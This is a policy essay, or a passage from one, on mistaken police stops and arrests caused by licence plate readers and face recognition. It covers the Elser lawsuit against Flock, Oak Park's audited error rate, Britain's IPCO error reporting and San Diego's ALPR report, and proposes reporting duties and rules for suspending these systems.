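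Most compensation comes from settlements, which range from Brandon Upchurch's reported $35,000 in Toledo to the $1.9 million that Aurora paid. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000. According to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, Woodruff's lawyer told the Associated Press that Detroit had also offered to settle with her, but they reached no agreement before she lost her lawsuit. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

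The agency that made the mistake is often the hardest to hold liable. In Newell's case, Milwaukee police made the error that led Brookfield officers to point their guns. Forgetting to remove a record is usually negligence, which is generally not enough for a constitutional claim, and state laws often shield public bodies from ordinary negligence suits. Private companies have less protection. Hertz, for instance, settled with customers it had reported as car thieves.

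Operators of shared systems are also hard to hold liable. Dillon at first sued the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the statewide face recognition system that misidentified him, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. His *First Amended Complaint* no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

Agencies that share records could agree by contract that whichever agency entered a wrong record, or failed to remove it, will repay the agency that stopped someone because of it. The cost would then fall on the agency that can prevent the next error. A police department could also promptly pay towing fees, lost wages and legal bills after any mistaken stop or arrest, whether or not anyone broke the law. Cities would probably want people to give up their right to sue in return. That is reasonable for a large settlement, but unfair when someone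 who is still out of work is only getting their bail costs back.

### Chrisanna Elser's suit against Flock

Companies that sell these systems commonly tell police to treat a match as a lead and verify it, and leave responsibility for the outcome with the police. Chrisanna Elser's lawsuit in Colorado, filed on 5 October 2026, may test how far that protects the companies.

On 22 September 2025 a thief took a $25 package from a porch in Bow Mar, a small town near Denver. Flock cameras had recorded Elser's truck entering the town at 11:52 a.m. and leaving at 12:09 p.m., around the time of the theft. According to Torpey's *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation* (2026), Sergeant Jamie Milliman came to her door five days later with a criminal summons and told her the case was "a lock". ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken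 theft charge* (2026) describes video of her offering him her truck's camera footage and her phone's location data, which he declines to look at.

Elser says she was at a tailor's more than a quarter of a mile from the porch during the theft. She also says in her complaint that the doorbell video shows a woman who doesn't look like her and who fled on foot. Elser was never in jail, but she had to do the investigation that police should have done. She and her husband contacted officials a dozen times in nine days before she sent the police chief, Bret Cottrell, a file of evidence. He voided the summons on 15 October and complimented her on the file. The department later reprimanded Milliman for his demeanour. By then Elser had told her employer, a financial firm, about the accusation, and she says the firm nearly put her on leave.

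Her claims against the various defendants differ:

- Against all of them, including the two towns whose police Milliman worked for, she claims that searching about a month of her truck's movements without a warrant was unconstitutional.
- Against the officers and towns, she claims malicious prosecution.
- Against Flock, she claims invasion of privacy, negligence and negligent design, because it let officers search its archive without a warrant, a case number or a supervisor's approval.

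The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so Elser has to show that Flock acted jointly with the police. She alleges that the company gave the officers access to its network and trained them to use it, according to *Flock Safety Sued After Police Track Colorado Woman* (Luckey, 2026). Flock answers that its cameras correctly located her truck and that police are responsible for interpreting the result.

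That is a good answer to the accusation of theft. Elser agrees that the cameras read her plate correctly, and the safeguards she wants might not have prevented the summons. Milliman was investigating a real theft, so he could presumably have supplied a case number, and a supervisor might well have approved the search. The mistake came afterwards, when he treated a truck driving through town as proof that its owner had stolen a package. Her privacy claim avoids this problem because she says the search itself was the harm.

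Other courts have recently taken that kind of claim seriously. On 1 October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma excluded evidence from a criminal case because a deputy had searched about a month of a driver's plate-reader history without a warrant. The Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) lets drivers in Boulder, Colorado, go ahead with a similar challenge. Police there can search 30 days of images from 31 intersections. If Elser wins on this point, police may need warrants to search stored records of drivers' movements. That would probably not affect hot list alerts, because the software checks each plate as it passes and doesn't need those records.

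Flock's disclaimer binds the police department that signed the contract, but it can't waive Elser's rights because she didn't sign it. Flock can still cite the disclaimer as evidence that the police, not the company, were supposed to check the result. No judge had ruled on any of this when Luckey wrote in October 2026. According to Slashdot's *Another Woman Sues Flock For Mistaken Crime Accusation By Police* (2026), a woman in Florida had sued the company over a mistaken accusation the week before.

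A driver whom police stopped because of a misread would be better placed to test the disclaimer, since the product itself would have failed, and so would a driver stopped because the software matches partial plates. The company would still argue that officers should have compared the plates. But courts don't always excuse a manufacturer because a user was careless, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the carelessness. A company that has seen dozens of reports of unverified stops would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen another.

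## Reporting errors and deciding whether to keep the system

When police stop the wrong driver, apologise and drive off, they usually leave no ticket, arrest report or court case that anyone could later count as a mistake. The officer has little reason to write down an embarrassing error, and the driver may never learn that a camera was involved. Los Angeles police had an outcome entry for every alert but still could not say how many innocent drivers they had stopped.

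Complaints are not a reliable way to find mistaken stops. In Oak Park, Illinois, a village next to Chicago, police made 15 mistaken stops in 21 months because of wrong records. Barnhart (2024), chair of the village's Citizens Police Oversight Committee, reports in *May 2024 Flock Analysis* that the committee received no specific complaint about any of them. He noted that most of the drivers lived elsewhere and probably didn't know how to complain. The committee knew about the 15 stops only because police gave it data on every stop in a monthly audit, which the Village of Oak Park's *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025) describes.

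### What a reporting duty must specify

A duty to report errors achieves little if police can decide for themselves what counts as one. Oak Park avoided this by having police report all stops, right or wrong, which also gave the committee a total to divide the mistakes by. A complete duty would settle five questions:

| Question | Workable answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Every stop, search, tow or arrest that follows an alert | Nobody has to admit fault before reporting |
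| Who reports? | The officer reports what happened, and the entering agency reports why the record was wrong | The officer often can't find out the cause |
| To whom? | A body outside the police that can see the record, the dispatch log and the video | It can check the officer's account |
| By when? | Five working days, or one day if police drew guns or jailed someone | Video and record histories may disappear |
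| What is published? | Every three months, the number of alerts, stops and mistakes, with the cause of each mistake and the force used | Residents can compare one list or type of alert with another |

### Errors in British communications data

Britain has a duty of this kind for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when, or which customer was using an internet address, but not what anyone said. As with a plate check, one wrong digit in an internet address can lead police to a stranger's home. A wrong hour can do the same, because providers move addresses from one customer to another.

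Under a 2018 code of practice, an authority that obtains data by mistake must tell an independent commissioner within five working days. If it catches the mistake before any data arrives, it only has to keep a record. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office counted 1,730 reportable errors in 2024, up from 1,551 in 2023 and 903 in 2018. The 2024 total was about 0.5% of the 345,567 authorisations for such data. About 42% of the 2024 errors involved a wrong identifier, such as a phone number, and 27% involved a wrong time or date.

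An error count can rise without people making more mistakes. At MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, recorded errors in handling large sets of personal data rose from 43 to 113 in a year, which IPCO attributes to stronger audits of staff's reasons for looking at the data. A police department that starts to look for wrong alerts should expect its count to rise at first, and a council that punishes the department for this will discourage it from looking.

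IPCO investigated nine of the 2024 errors as potentially serious. In four of them, officers went to the wrong address. One case began with several internet addresses linked to child grooming. Officers questioned the people at one home, then found no connection with their main suspect. The phone or internet company had supplied a shortened internet address, and had said so in a declaration attached to the data.

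The commissioner must tell a victim about an error only if it meets three conditions: a public authority made it, it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and telling the person is in the public interest. In 2024 he found no error that met this test. IPCO explains that the cases involved officers trying to help people in crisis, but this explanation doesn't fit the household questioned about grooming. IPCO judged that the visit had done the household no significant harm, but didn't say whether anyone had asked them.

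An arrest is more likely to meet the test. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists two serious errors among 11 investigations in 2023, one of them a wrongful arrest. In an earlier case, an innocent person was arrested, and IPCO told them about the error and their right to apply to a tribunal. A small slip can lead to a wrongful arrest. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a staff member who selected 2019 instead of 2018 in a request for a customer's details, after which police arrested the wrong customer.

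Comparing the number of serious errors across years is risky because the term has had two meanings. McNamara (2019) explains in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* that the commissioner's first report used it for certain kinds of event, such as a wrongful arrest, and 24 of 33 investigations qualified. The legal test for telling victims is based on how much harm the error did. The fall from 24 serious errors to none is therefore not evidence that the system became safer.

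The test also leaves out mistakes by phone and internet companies. Early in 2024, faults in one company's retrieval system put anomalies into records it gave to every police force. IPCO was satisfied that nobody had been harmed, but its role was limited because no public authority had made the mistake. A plate-reader law with a similar gap would not cover misreads by a vendor's software, or perhaps outdated records from another state.

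### Six matches from one pair of crossed wires

A case from Wales shows that a victim may get little even after everyone accepts that police had the wrong person. In *AFG and Others v Chief Constable of Dyfed Powys Police* (2025), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal calls the three victims AFG, SPR and FYC to protect their identities.

In August 2016 police searched AFG's home for indecent images of children because BT, the internet provider, had linked his account to an IP address used to share such images. They took devices from AFG, SPR and FYC and found no images. By then AFG's employer had put him on restricted duties, SPR had lost a job offer, and officials had told FYC that she could not live alone with her children until the investigation cleared her.

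Police closed the case, but someone kept sharing images. By January 2017, BT had linked six internet addresses to AFG's home. Officers searched the home again and examined the router, which had been using a different internet address from the one BT had linked to it. BT then found that two wires in a street cabinet had been crossed for about eight years. This one fault had caused all six matches, which together looked like overwhelming evidence. The person sharing the images lived nearby and was later convicted.

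Police told AFG about the mistake on the day they arrested the neighbour and reported it to the commissioner's predecessor. Under the current test, the commissioner would not have had to tell AFG, because BT had made the error.

The tribunal dismissed the claims in October 2025, nine years after the first search, and ordered no remedy. It found that police could not have foreseen the crossed wires when they asked BT for the data. It had no power to rule on the searches, which fall to the civil courts. The finding about the requests seems fair. But officers eventually found the fault by examining the router, so doing this during the first search might have exposed it more than five months earlier. An error report that recorded only that nobody was at fault would leave out this possible improvement.

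### Oak Park counted its mistakes

Oak Park's eight Flock cameras scanned more than five million plates between August 2022 and April 2024, and police made 37 stops because of their alerts. Of these, 32 were for cars reported stolen, and Barnhart counts 15 of the 32 (47%) as errors caused by LEADS, the Illinois police database. With so few stops, the long-run share could be from about 31% to 64%, but even 31% is high. The other five stops concerned a robbery, gunfire or drivers fleeing police, and the committee reported no record errors among them.

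According to the Village of Oak Park, officers were supposed to check that the camera had read the plate correctly, that the state was right and that the alert was still current. Barnhart doesn't say whether they did. If they checked against LEADS, they would have found the same mistake there. Only eight of the 32 cars had been reported stolen in Oak Park, so at least seven of the 15 wrong records came from elsewhere.

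In all but one of the mistaken stops, everyone in the car was Black; police did not report race in the other. About 76% of all the stops involved Black drivers. If the errors had fallen at random among the drivers police stopped, the chance of such a result would have been about 1%. The memo doesn't establish the reason, which could be whose cars are stolen and recovered, or which alerts officers chose to pursue.

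A majority of the committee recommended ending the contract. Its main argument about errors was that Oak Park could not correct other agencies' records, so the only proper remedy was to take the cameras down. That doesn't follow, because police could have phoned the entering agency before each stop, or ignored stolen-car alerts altogether, which would have prevented all 15 mistakes and kept the five other stops. The committee considered such changes insufficient, partly because it feared that other agencies would misuse the data.

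The committee had stronger doubts about the benefits. Police made no stops in the first four months of 2024, although the cameras flagged 140 stolen cars and 13 missing people in April alone. The department blamed a shortage of officers. In June 2022, before the cameras went live, the committee had suggested ways to measure success, which it said the village had ignored.

The trustees renewed the contract for two years in June 2024, days after the memo. In the second half of that year, police made two stops, both over violent crimes, that led to four arrests and recovered two guns. The committee repeatedly asked police what they had achieved by searching the stored images, but police would not provide the data. The committee could count the harm from alerts but had little evidence of benefits to weigh against it.

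The trustees ended the contract on 5 August 2025. *Oak Park's Termination of Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2025), a summary by the campaign group Ban the Cams, reports that four of them chose this over a 90-day shutdown. *With immigration concerns, Flock's future in Oak Park debated* (2025) reports that two trustees objected that the data could help immigration enforcement and said they distrusted Flock. The police chief had acknowledged that another Illinois department had used Oak Park's data in an immigration-related case. Wrong stops were not the main reason for the decision, and a year earlier the published 47% error rate had not been enough to change the vote.

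### What is missing for face recognition

Police in the United States are known to have wrongly arrested at least 17 people after a false face match. That number will probably keep growing as old cases come to light, even if police never make another such arrest.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why a raw count of reported incidents can't show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. The count depends on how likely people are to report an incident, how much the system is used and how often its use does harm. They estimate that conversations in which chatbots responded badly to users at risk of self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which this could happen rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of harm per conversation therefore fell by about 44%.

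Their method starts with an exact question that specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm and the period. For face recognition, the question could be, "Among people whom police investigate after a face search, how many do police wrongly arrest each year?" Related questions need different totals.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests per search | Innocent people arrested after a false match | All face searches | No national count of either, though Detroit publishes its searches |
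| Share of leads that are wrong | Leads that name an innocent person | All leads | Police may never learn whether a lead they dropped was right |
| Share of arrests that are wrong | Innocent people arrested after a false match | All arrests after a face search | Even Detroit has no figure for these arrests |

The known cases give only a minimum for the numerator. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a case has to pass to enter a public database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises the technology's part in it, a record survives, the record reaches someone who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. The real chances of passing each filter are unknown, but if each were 70%, only about 12% of cases would appear.

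Police could supply most of the missing numbers by adding one compulsory field to every arrest report to record whether a face search preceded the arrest. Prosecutors would then mark the cases they dropped because police had the wrong person. Analysts should count each case in the year of the arrest and revise old totals as cases emerge, so that a wrongful arrest from 2021 that becomes public in 2026 isn't mistaken for a new failure.

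### San Diego's annual report

San Diego publishes much more about the benefits of its plate readers than Oak Park's committee received. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) covers 2024, when the city was installing cameras at 500 locations. Officers searched the images more than 140,000 times, and the department says the searches played a key role in 294 cases. It credits the system with helping to arrest 208 suspects and recover 223 stolen vehicles and ten guns. It also says that plate readers helped investigate a third of the year's 35 homicides, and that police could not have solved four of them otherwise.

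Those four cases deserve a lot of weight, as does that of the kidnapping victim whom police found within minutes of an alert. The recovered property was worth about $3 million, close to the $3.5 million the city paid in 2024 for the cameras, their installation, and a set of video cameras on the same streetlights.

A council deciding whether to keep the system would still not know how many mistakes the system had led to. The summary has no figure for wrong alerts or for innocent people stopped, and a count of arrests can include wrongful ones. For example, the system "supported" the 2025 arrest of Hugo Parra, which police made because of a camera record of a different red Alfa Romeo. The department's weekly audits check users' training, the deletion of old data and whether each search has a valid case number. A separate internal audit found that a wrong setting had let other California agencies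 search the city's plate data. The department counts 12,914 such searches, though its daily figures add up to 12,814. These audits matter for privacy, but a search with a valid case number can still lead police to the wrong car.

The council would also need to know what would have happened without the cameras. The department admits that before it bought the system, it did not record how long cases took or how many hours officers spent on them. It may still be able to make part of the comparison, because it installed the cameras gradually and had not finished by the end of 2024. It could compare how the recovery of stolen cars changed in areas that got cameras early and areas that got them late. If recovery improved no more in the early areas, many of the 223 cars would probably have been found anyway.

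### Finding causes before assigning blame

Counting errors doesn't explain why they happened, and investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they find that person. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, adapted a method called sentinel event review from medicine and aviation. A sentinel event is an unintended bad outcome, such as a wrongful arrest, that points to weaknesses in the wider system. Everyone involved, including other agencies, works out together how it happened, while a separate process handles discipline.

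The institute tried the method in Baltimore, Milwaukee and Philadelphia in 2014. The trials showed that agencies with competing interests could review a shared failure together. The trials were not designed to test whether the reviews prevented later errors, so the argument for such reviews is based largely on experience in other fields.

Milwaukee police nevertheless treated the forgotten alert for Amber Newell's car as a personnel issue. Sentinel event reviewers would have asked why a car could be released while its alert was still active, and how many other released cars still had active alerts. Comparing the list of released cars with the active alerts could answer the second question in a day, and might spare another driver a stop at gunpoint.

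People will speak more openly in such a review if their employer can't use their words to punish them. But a victim may reasonably see a confidential meeting of officials as a cover-up. IPCO partly addresses this by publishing a short account of each serious-error investigation that gives the type of mistake, the consequence and any corrective step, but doesn't name the authority or the staff. A police department could publish the same details under its own name and give the victim the full findings.

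### When to suspend a list, an alert or the whole system

Councils usually vote on whether to keep or end a contract, but smaller steps can prevent harm much sooner. The rules below are proposals based on the cases described with them.

| Step | When to take it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop acting on one record | Any officer establishes that it is wrong | Newell, Kyle Dausman |
| Require confirmation from the entering agency before any stop based on one list | Three of the last ten stops based on it were mistakes | Oak Park |
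| Switch off one type of alert | Mistakes continue despite confirmation, or staff can't check the volume | Oakland |
| Suspend all stops based on alerts | The fault could affect any alert, or officers ignore a negative check | Aurora, Gunnison |
| End the system | Police won't report errors, break limits on using the data, or can't show enough benefit after repairs | Oak Park |

The three-in-ten rule would have worked quickly in Oak Park. At the village's error rate of 47%, the chance of at least three mistakes in the first ten stolen-car stops was 92%, and ten stops would have taken five or six months at the usual pace. At an error rate of 5%, the chance would have been about 1%. Checking the last ten stops after every new one would cause more false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to some extra phone calls.

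Three mistakes would be far too many for arrests based on face recognition, because a single one can put someone in jail for months. After one wrongful arrest, police should pause arrests based on face searches until reviewers know why it happened. Under this rule, Detroit would have paused these arrests by 2020, three years before its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff.

Under the same rules, London's Metropolitan Police would keep using live facial recognition cameras, since they made about 160 arrests for each person they stopped over a false match. Police in Oak Park made 17 correct stolen-car stops and 15 mistaken ones. Those stops would be justified only if the average correct stop did nearly as much good as the average mistaken stop did harm. That is hard to believe if officers draw their guns and the likely gain is a recovered car. It is easier to believe for kidnapping alerts, so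 a department should judge each type of alert separately.

A city that suspends stops also loses less than supporters may fear, because much of San Diego's evidence comes from detectives searching stored images, which can continue while patrol officers ignore stolen-car alerts. But suspending stops would not have satisfied the Oak Park trustees, whose main worry was who could use the stored data. Changing the hot list won't address that concern, so a council that shares it has to restrict access to the data or delete it.

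A suspension needs a test for when to end it. Staff could check the next 30 alerts of the suspended type with the agency that entered each record, without stopping anyone. If none were wrong, the true error rate would probably be below 10%. At the rate of alerts in April 2024, Oak Park could have finished in about a week. The police chief should be able to order a suspension immediately, but somebody outside the department should decide when it ends, using a limit that the council published before it bought the cameras.
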